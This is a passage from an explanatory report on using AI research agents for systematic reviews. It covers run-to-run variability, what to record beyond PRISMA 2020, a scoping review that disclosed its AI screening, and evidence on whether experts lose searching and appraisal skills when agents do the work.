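The two figures for Perplexity are very different, which shows how much the results depend on how researchers measure agreement. Two reports that cite different pages of the same website agree only if the researchers count websites rather than links. Agreement also depends on the question. Thousands of web pages could support a general report on cybersecurity, while a narrow clinical question may have only eight relevant trials, so two runs would probably agree much more on which trials to cite. Still, none of these results shows enough agreement for a panel that wants to repeat a search.

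Different sources can still lead to the same conclusion. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) asked a working agentic search system 739 questions about product documentation, ten times each. The system retrieved the right page at least once for 69.4% of the questions and all ten times for 50.9%. A language model compared each pair of answers to the same question and judged that about a quarter of the pairs (8,092 of 33,255) differed in content, while the rest gave the same answer, often in different words. These were single questions about products, so the figure may not carry over to systematic reviews, where a one in four chance of a different answer would be alarming.

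Most of this variation seems to come from the search. In 44% of the pairs that differed, the two runs first diverged in how they searched, most often because they started with a different number of searches. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), a study of AI search on the discussion site Reddit, found that when two runs in large communities retrieved the same posts, 89.6% of the answers were nearly identical.

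Screening a fixed set of papers is much easier to repeat. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews*, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 made exactly the same full-text decisions in three runs because the researchers could fix the seed, a number that determines the model's random choices. Gemini 2.0 Flash had no such setting, but its results varied only slightly. It kept 78–82 papers in one review and 43–44 in another.

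Developers can also make the search more consistent. In *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026) added randomness to one part of an agent at a time and found that it did the most damage early in the run and when the agent draws inferences. They then made the agent write its notes in a fixed structure and combined several sets of early queries. These changes reduced the average variation by 22% without making the answers less accurate.

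Even an agent that always behaved the same way would get different results if the search engine changed. *DR Tulu* (2025) reports that the same query returned noticeably different results when the researchers repeated it shortly afterwards, and that the differences were larger after a week. Some agents search through a commercial service that does not publish its index or ranking method. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) gives this as the reason nobody can repeat a run exactly.

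Saving everything the search returned lets other people repeat the screening, by hand or with another model, even though they can't repeat the search itself. Because results vary between runs, a team can also run the search several times and pool the results. In the product test, a single run found the right page 61.5% of the time on average, and ten runs together found it for about 8% more of the questions.

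### How repeatable human reviews are

Human reviews are not perfectly repeatable either. In *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) asked two information specialists, each with over 25 years' experience, to rerun the database searches from ten published reviews. The number of records found differed from the original number by more than 10% in 25 of 43 searches for one specialist and in 21 for the other. The study included only reviews that had published their full search strategies, so the average published search is probably harder to repeat.

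Two other researchers repeated the full-text screening, data extraction and main meta-analysis of each review. At first, eight of the ten meta-analyses differed from the original by more than 10% in the result or the width of its confidence interval. After the researchers found and corrected the discrepancies they could, five still differed by that much. But only one of the first attempts changed the direction or statistical significance of the result, and none did after the corrections.

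These figures count records or compare pooled results, so they can't be compared directly with the overlap between deep-research reports. More importantly, the researchers could usually work out why their results differed. They traced most of the remaining variation to unclear reporting and to the original reviewers' extraction errors. Nobody could do this for an agent's run without a record of its queries and decisions.

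### What to record

PRISMA 2020, the standard checklist for reporting systematic reviews, has 27 items and a flow diagram of how many records the team found, excluded and kept. It appeared in 2021, before ChatGPT, but it does cover automation. Reviewers have to describe any automation tools they used in screening, and the diagram separates the records that people excluded from those that tools excluded. A deep-research system needs a fuller record:

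| Item | PRISMA 2020 | What to add for a deep-research system |
|---|---|---|
| Question and criteria | Required | The exact wording the system received |
| Databases, dates and queries | Full strategy for each source, and the date of the last search | Every query the agent sent, and what each one returned |
| Model and version | Only as details of an automation tool | The name, version, settings and date of use for each step |
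| Prompts | No specific item | The full text, including later instructions |
| Excluded records | Numbers at each stage, with reasons for papers excluded at full text | A decision and a reason for every record |
| Human decisions | How many people screened, and whether they worked independently | Who changed or accepted each AI decision, and whether they saw it before judging |
| Deviations from the protocol | Required | Any change of model or prompt during the review |

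The largest addition would be a reason for every excluded record. Human screeners would need weeks to write thousands of reasons, while a model can produce them in very little extra time. The model's reasons may not be the true causes of its decisions, but readers can use them to sort the exclusions and look for a criterion that the model has misread.

Guidance on AI is moving in the same direction. The joint position statement from Cochrane and its partners already requires disclosure. Cruz and colleagues quote the 2026 ARISMA guidelines, which describe AI as an "inspected, benchmarked, logged, and reversible assistant rather than an autonomous reviewer". Requiring AI to be reversible is useful because a team can undo a bad decision only if it has kept the kind of record that the system discarded.

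Software alone can't make a review comply with PRISMA. Cruz and colleagues checked their own system, PARIS, against the 27-item checklist and found that it fully supports 8 items and partly supports 11. The people doing the review have to supply the rest.

Other professions need different records. Patent searchers may file a search report that lists each query and the number of documents it found. An agent could easily produce this report. Lawyers may want to keep an equally full record without sharing it, because their prompts can reveal how they plan to argue a case.

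### A review that disclosed its AI screening

In November 2026 a scoping review, which maps the studies on a subject without pooling their results, put this kind of disclosure to an unusually hard test. Qin, Moghadasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, reviewed AI software that measures plaque, the fatty deposits in the heart's arteries, on CT scans. They also used AI for most of the review itself:

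| Stage | Records | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| First screen, titles only | 1,415 | An AI agent, using rules set by the corresponding author |
| Assessment of the selected records, plus six the authors added | 141 | The corresponding author, alone |
| Second screen of the rejected records | 1,280 | AI agents, with the author accepting their advice on unsettled cases |
| Screen of a later, broader search | 3,634 | Two AI passes, with the author accepting AI advice on the 335 unsettled records |

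In the first screen, the agent saw titles cut off at 118 characters and no abstracts, and it selected 135 records. During revision, new agent sessions read the titles and abstracts of the 1,280 rejected records under a written protocol and judged 110 of them eligible. The review had previously included 121 records, so if the later decisions were right, the first screen had kept only about half of the eligible records.

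Readers can check much of this. Qin and colleagues published their queries word for word, the raw search results, the list of titles the agent saw and the protocol for the second screen. For the later search, they list both AI decisions on every record, the final decision, the rule behind it and a one-line reason. They also computed a digital fingerprint of each file of AI decisions before comparing the two passes, so that anyone could detect a later change. A cardiologist who doubts the screening can judge a sample of 50 exclusions herself.

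Nobody can reconstruct the review's first screen, because the prompt was not kept. The paper names four models that made up the agent but doesn't say which of them read the titles. No reasons were recorded for six of the seven records that an author, rather than the agent, excluded. The review also had no registered protocol, so readers can't compare the original plan with what was done.

The later checks also don't rule out more missed studies. A second AI session reread 50 of the 1,155 records that the first had excluded in the rescreen and found none eligible, which is still compatible with about 80 missed records. For the later search, an AI session reread 100 of 3,054 exclusions and also found none eligible, which is compatible with about 110 missed records. The AI sessions used the same model and instructions, so they could also share errors that comparing their decisions would not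 reveal. Readers can't confirm that the sessions worked independently, because the sessions shared a folder and the only evidence that they didn't look at each other's decisions is their own report.

Human judgement was concentrated in one person. The corresponding author set the rules for the first screen and decided on the 141 records from their titles and abstracts. In the second screen, he read the AI's written assessments of the unsettled records and then accepted its recommendations. He accepted all the recommendations for the 335 unsettled records from the later search in a single instruction, without reviewing them individually. PRISMA's flow diagram could show those as human decisions, although the AI effectively made them. No two people independently carried out any step of the review.

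The missed records nearly doubled the number of studies in the review but changed its overall map of the evidence very little. They mattered more for claims that something did not exist. Qin and colleagues ran targeted searches to test the most important of these claims, found that two were wrong, and corrected them. A review that reports gaps in the evidence therefore needs a particularly good record of its search.

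This review should not look worse than others because it disclosed so much. It could have said only that "AI assisted with screening" and that the author made the final decisions. Both statements would have been true, but readers would not have learned that the screen missed about half of the eligible records.

### Making every step leave a record

Qin and colleagues had to repair their record afterwards. *Evidence-based AI* (Luechtefeld and Hartung, 2026) proposes software that would avoid such repairs by stopping until each step has produced an output that a person can inspect. The design, called the Evidence-based Agent Stack, is intended mainly for toxicology and chemical regulation.

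The stack divides a review among nine specialised agents. The first writes the protocol and locks it before screening begins. Later deviations go in a log. The retrieval agent must record its queries, dates, sources and retrieved passages, and the screening agent must give a reason for each exclusion and list any conflicts. The extraction agent must link every value to the passage it came from and write "not reported" where a paper gives no value. The other agents assess bias, combine the results, map causes, record uncertainty and turn the evidence into recommendations. Trained experts settle conflicts and make the final decisions.

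Qin and colleagues could hardly have lost the prompt for their first screen with such a system, if it stored prompts along with the other outputs. But the stack is a proposal, and nobody seems to have tested it as a whole. Luechtefeld and Hartung themselves note that there is little published evidence on how accurate or safe agents are in evidence synthesis.

PARIS, which Cruz and colleagues built on much the same principle, comes closest to a test of it. Each agent must save a file, and a controlling agent checks that the file exists and has the right form before the next step starts. Agents must also recalculate all counts from the decision logs. Yet when the team audited two complete runs, the number of records was inconsistent from one agent's file to the next, and some decisions at human checkpoints were missing or had been left to the AI. Checking a file's form doesn't catch errors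 in its contents, so the files still need to be compared with each other. Ordinary code could compare the counts, but only the person named in the record can confirm that she made the decisions attributed to her.

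## Keeping the experts' skill in searching and judging

Every check described so far depends on a person with the skill to carry it out. A librarian who has written many queries notices when one leaves out an older drug name, and a cardiologist who has read the large trials notices when they are missing. If agents do most of the searching, these experts may get out of practice, and the people who replace them may never learn these skills.

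### Lost skill, missing skill and poor performance

Suppose a librarian approves an agent's plan that has a bad date limit. She may have lost the skill of spotting such limits. She may never have learned it, because agents already did the searching when she entered the profession. Or she may have the skill but not have looked, because the plan seemed fine.

Deskilling means losing a skill or never acquiring it. Failing to check a system's output is automation bias, which can affect someone whose skill is intact, and a better checkpoint may be enough to fix it. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions about mammograms performed badly on that task, but nobody tested whether they had become worse at reading mammograms without suggestions.

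To find out whether a skill has changed, researchers have to take the AI away. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes the change as

$$\Delta K = K_1 - K_0$$

Here $K_0$ is what a person can do without AI before a period of using it, and $K_1$ is what she can do without AI afterwards. An expert who loses skill has a negative $\Delta K$. A beginner's $\Delta K$ can be positive even if AI has slowed her learning, so researchers need to compare her with a similar beginner who learned without it.

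Nobody seems to have published such a measurement for professional searchers. It would require librarians, reviewers or lawyers to search unaided, use an agent for some months, and then search unaided again. Evidence on clinicians is also scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, which draws on searches of four databases in July and August 2026, identifies only one study of doctors' unaided performance after exposure to AI, on colonoscopy. Wong and colleagues warn that relying on deep-research agents may erode clinicians' ability to appraise evidence, and *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) predicts that new scholars who skip the early stages of research will be unable to spot technical errors, but neither claim is based on measurements.

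### Unaided colonoscopy after exposure to AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the colon and looks for polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible polyps on the screen as she looks. The usual measure of her skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews the study that started the debate, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it for only some patients. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop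 of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may explain the drop. Zhou points out that the two groups of patients differed and that the paper doesn't report how long the doctors spent looking. But more of the later patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas, so that difference should have raised the rate slightly. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may mostly have missed less dangerous growths.

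Two British professors commented in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Venet Osmani said that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they had changed their habits instead. Allan Tucker thought the work looked solid, but noted that the doctors used only one AI system and that their departments went through major changes during the study.

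The doctors seem more likely to have changed their habits than lost their skill. In an earlier experiment, doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the software to mark a polyp may scan less thoroughly when it is off, though she still knows what one looks like.

A Norwegian trial points the same way. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up. This is the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

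| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors showed a statistically significant improvement with AI, and neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline was temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Polish situation is more realistic for professional search, because few librarians will give up agents altogether but many will still do some searches by hand.

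The Norwegian trial is less reassuring than its headline result suggests. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall seen in Poland. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the final phase, but they were hardly better than at the start after adjustment for differences between individual doctors. They may already have reached their plateau, or AI may have slowed their learning. It is impossible to tell which from this trial, because it had no group that trained without AI.

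Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared doctors who had trained with AI to doctors who had trained without it. They report that training with AI improved the quality of later colonoscopies, but they looked back at the records of only six doctors.

This evidence doesn't apply very directly to searching. With the colonoscopy software, the doctor still holds the camera and watches the screen, whereas an agent does nearly the whole search, so the searcher gets much less practice. But the doctor has to notice a polyp in the moment, while a searcher can spend an hour on a query and look up what she has forgotten. The colonoscopy studies make it plausible that experts become less watchful within months of getting an AI tool, but give little reason to think that they permanently lose what they know.

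### What people learn from a search and from a summary

An expert who reads an agent's report may learn less about the literature than she would have by searching. This is a premise of the argument against delegation, and it now has some experimental support. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, ran seven experiments with 10,462 people, who learned about a topic from AI summaries or from an ordinary web search and then wrote advice on it. Those who had read summaries reported shallower knowledge, even when the core facts were the same and when the summary came with live web links.

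According to infoDOCKET (2025), 1,501 evaluators who didn't know how the writers had done their research rated advice based on AI summaries as less helpful, informative and trustworthy than advice based on searching. Melumad and Yun think this is because people who search have to find the sources and put them together themselves.

Professionals may behave differently from the participants in these experiments. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that the participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, and that people with a personal stake in the result might learn more. Specialists also already have a framework they can fit a summary into. And the experiments measured how deep people felt their knowledge was and how good their advice was, but not whether they could spot a missing study.

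Smaller studies of students fit the same pattern. Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, found that students who used a language model for research put in less mental effort than those who used a search engine, but went into less depth. In *Information-seeking process and clinical scenario solving*, nursing students drew concept maps of a trauma case and a diabetes case before and after searching for information, and the later maps scored higher. The higher scores show that people learn by searching, but not that they learn more than they would from a good summary.

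These experiments are about knowledge of one topic, so they provide little evidence about a general decline in skill, but they are relevant to how well an expert knows the subject of a single report. A geriatrician who has only read an agent's account of blood thinners will probably know that literature less well than if she had searched it herself, even if her search skills remain good. Reading several of the original papers should make up part of the difference, and she has to open the most important ones anyway to check the claims.

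### Experiments on learning with AI

More researchers have studied beginners. Fan reviews experiments by Bastani, Barcaui, and Contractor and Reyes, among others. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, add three randomised trials with 1,222 people in total, and the table includes the one with the soundest design. In every case, the researchers tested people after taking the AI away:

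| Experiment | People | AI help | Unaided result, compared with people who had no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | About 1,000 school students learning maths | Full answers | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues | The same trial | Hints only | No detectable difference |
| Barcaui | 120 students | Unrestricted chatbot | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 people | AI assistant | 0.27 standard deviations higher |
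| Liu and colleagues | 585 adults doing fractions | Full answers on request | 71% solved, against 77% |

The kind of help people ask for seems to matter a good deal. In the fractions trial, people who mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who'd had no AI. Contractor and Reyes found the largest gains among people who asked the assistant to explain things. But these people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener. Fan therefore thinks it likely but unproven that the result depends on who does the thinking.

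The experiment closest to professional work is in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most with at least seven years' experience, to use a software library that was new to them. Half could get help from GPT-4o, including complete solutions. In a quiz straight afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the work. The AI group was also not significantly faster at the task. An expert can evidently be a beginner again when the material is new, as a good medical librarian is with her first toxicology question.

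The largest gap was in debugging, or finding out why code fails, a skill that people need to oversee AI. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned this by running into more errors and fixing them. Seven people who asked the AI only about concepts averaged 65%, while four who let it write everything averaged 39%, though these groups are tiny.

Searchers probably do not learn from their errors as programmers do. Faulty code usually crashes or gives an obviously wrong result, but a query that lacks an important synonym runs without error, and the searcher may never find out what it missed. When a researcher monitored law students' searches for a year, the students became faster but made no fewer errors. Practice by hand may therefore teach searchers less than it teaches programmers, unless someone shows them what they missed.

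It is also hard to judge people's unaided skill from work they did with AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gave people logic puzzles before, during and after access to AI. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone, and their earlier results with AI made them look more skilled than they were. People who had put in more independent effort improved more. A library that judges its staff by the reports they produce with an agent could likewise overestimate their unaided skill.

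Using AI may affect the ability to judge claims differently from the ability to solve puzzles. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which AI made people more accurate while they used it, but over several weeks their accuracy on new items immediately after using it declined. Another study it cites found neither a loss of skill nor any lasting benefit. Overseers mostly verify claims, so it would be good to have more research on verification and less on fraction problems.

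Most of these experiments lasted minutes or weeks. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers students on a commercial maths platform for nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. They spent less time studying the kinds of problems AI can easily solve. Their results fell on supervised tests but rose on unsupervised ones, where they were presumably using AI. The study was observational, but it suggests the effects persist outside the laboratory.

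Some evidence favours AI. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pools 12 trials of personalised learning aids built on language models, with 955 students in total. The aids raised knowledge by about half a standard deviation on average, but the certainty of this evidence was very low, and results varied so much that a new trial could easily find harm. Unlike these aids, a deep-research agent is designed to deliver a report rather than to teach, so it probably resembles the unrestricted chatbots more than the tutors.

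### The case for letting old skills go

Better tools have often made a skill unnecessary. Until the 1990s, librarians ran many database searches for doctors, because the systems used command languages and often charged by the minute. Free services such as PubMed then let doctors search for themselves. Most doctors never learned the commands, and hardly anyone would want to return to the old systems.

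A similar change may be under way in other professions. In *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026), some writers said they had stopped maintaining skills such as developing a character's voice, while one described putting more effort into strategy and editing AI output. These accounts are self-reported, and nobody tested the writers' work. But the choice they describe is reasonable. A librarian who no longer memorises truncation symbols might likewise use the time to learn how agents fail.

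Losing some unaided skill may also be worthwhile if people do better with the tool. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. If a doctor always has the software, patients benefit even if the doctor's unaided skill declines. Similarly, people who rely on a review are better off if a librarian and an agent together miss fewer trials than the librarian used to miss alone.

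Experts need to keep their skill in searching and judging largely because research agents are unreliable. *The calculator analogy* argues that language models will probably have the same kinds of effect on learning as earlier tools, but with greater opportunities and graver risks. Someone who uses a calculator doesn't need long division to catch its mistakes, because it makes almost none. Agents still miss relevant studies and cite pages that don't support their claims, so somebody has to notice. If they became as dependable as calculators, much of the reason for preserving the skill would disappear.

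The history of PubMed is also less encouraging than it seems, because librarians went on doing the most demanding searches after doctors began to search for themselves. The people who most needed the skill therefore kept it. Agents could take over those searches too, which would leave nobody practising the skill.

### What an overseer still needs to know

Checking an AI-assisted review takes skill in searching for and judging evidence, as a recent case shows. *When AI Meets Systematic Reviews* (Salehi-Pourmehr, Kabiri and Hajebrahimi, 2026) gives a supervisor's account of a doctoral student who used an AI tool to complete a review of 59 studies in about two days. The manuscript looked professional and impressed the supervisor at first, but she then saw that the search strategy did not properly match the question, the data tables omitted information found only in the full papers, and the student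 had begun to rate the certainty of the evidence without first assessing the studies for bias. She asked an experienced librarian to redo the search.

This is one anecdote, and the student might have made the same mistakes without AI. The supervisor also could not say how many studies the original search had missed. But she noticed the problems because she had conducted and taught reviews for years. She needed to know what each step was for and what good work looked like, though she didn't need to be fast at any of the steps.

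For an agent's search, the old skills divide roughly as follows:

| Skill | Does an overseer need it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering each database's symbols | Hardly | She can look them up |
| Reading a query line by line | Yes | A misspelled term such as "accupunct$" can run without an error message |
| Knowing the subject's vocabulary | Yes, or a colleague must | Nothing in a query shows that an older drug name is missing |
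| Knowing where evidence is kept | Yes | A report won't reveal an unpublished trial that the agent could not reach |
| Screening thousands of abstracts | Less than before | She needs to judge difficult cases well, not all cases quickly |
| Appraising a study | Yes | A fluent report can overstate weak evidence |

Reading queries is the easiest of these to underrate. *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (2025) added an automatic check because language models sometimes write queries so malformed that they retrieve nothing. Software can catch those, but when a query returns 2,000 plausible records and joins two concepts with AND where it needed OR, finding the mistake still takes a reader who understands the query.

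An overseer also needs skills that few librarians had to learn before, such as choosing seed studies that test a search well and reading the log of an agent's run. Nobody knows whether people can learn to criticise queries well without having written many. The debugging result suggests that writing them helps, but a course in finding faults in other people's queries might work just as well and take less time.

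### Ways to keep the skill

Experts could do some searches without AI to maintain their skills. The median search by a healthcare information professional takes four hours, so one a month would take about 48 hours a year. A team that wants an independent expert search to test an agent's recall can use one of these. The searcher should then compare her results with the agent's, since she will learn most from the studies she missed.

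There is no direct evidence that this preserves skill, and the Polish study gives some reason for doubt. After the doctors began using AI, they still did 648 of 1,382 colonoscopies without it, yet their unaided detection rate fell. If the fall was real, working unaided nearly half the time did not prevent it. Perhaps the doctors needed to pay attention differently rather than practise more. If so, a searcher may benefit more from working unaided when she knows that someone will check her results.

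A quicker practice is to form a view before reading the AI's report, as a good checkpoint already requires. This makes the expert less likely to defer to the agent and forces her to recall what she knows. Fan cites research showing that such effort often makes learning last longer. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes that clinicians form their own hypotheses first, but no study seems to have tested whether the habit preserves skill over months. It is still worth doing because it takes only five minutes.

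Many people would have beginners learn to do the work by hand before giving them agents. The maths and programming experiments support this, but the endoscopy studies don't clearly, and nobody has compared the two orders for teaching people to search. There is also no agreed amount of practice. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study that put the number of colonoscopies a trainee needs at 325 in men and 539 in women, but library schools have no such figure for search strategies.

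A sensible compromise is to let beginners use AI for feedback on work they have already done. A trainee would write a complete search strategy, run it, and only then ask an agent to criticise it and show which studies it missed. Fan describes a trial with 968 people in which participants practised empathic communication while AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures. Another trial in the same review suggests that the feedback should be specific. Students who received only questions to reflect on revised their work less often than students who also received direct suggestions.

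Keeping librarians on review teams preserves search skill in an organisation even if most of its clinicians never had it. Studies already link information specialists to better searches, which is reason enough to keep them, but don't show that the specialists' own skill will last. A librarian who spends her days approving an agent's queries will get out of practice. She needs to keep writing search strategies for the hardest questions, and a manager who cuts her hours because the agent is fast should count her lost practice as a disadvantage.

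Finally, an organisation can measure whether its experts are getting worse at searching and judging. Norway could study its endoscopists because it has a national register of colonoscopies, but professional search has nothing comparable. A library could build a small register of its own by testing each searcher twice a year. It would give them the question from a finished review, block access to the review, and record what share of the included studies they find without AI. It could test their checking in a similar way, by planting errors for them to find.

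One person's results will vary too much to show a modest decline. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of planted errors this year and 60% next year. The organisation would need about 360 planted errors each year to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5% significance level. That is far too many for one reviewer, but 18 reviewers could check 20 each. The errors should be equally difficult in both years, and some reviewers should use agents much less than the others. Otherwise, a fall could be explained by the same factors other than lost skill as the one in Poland.
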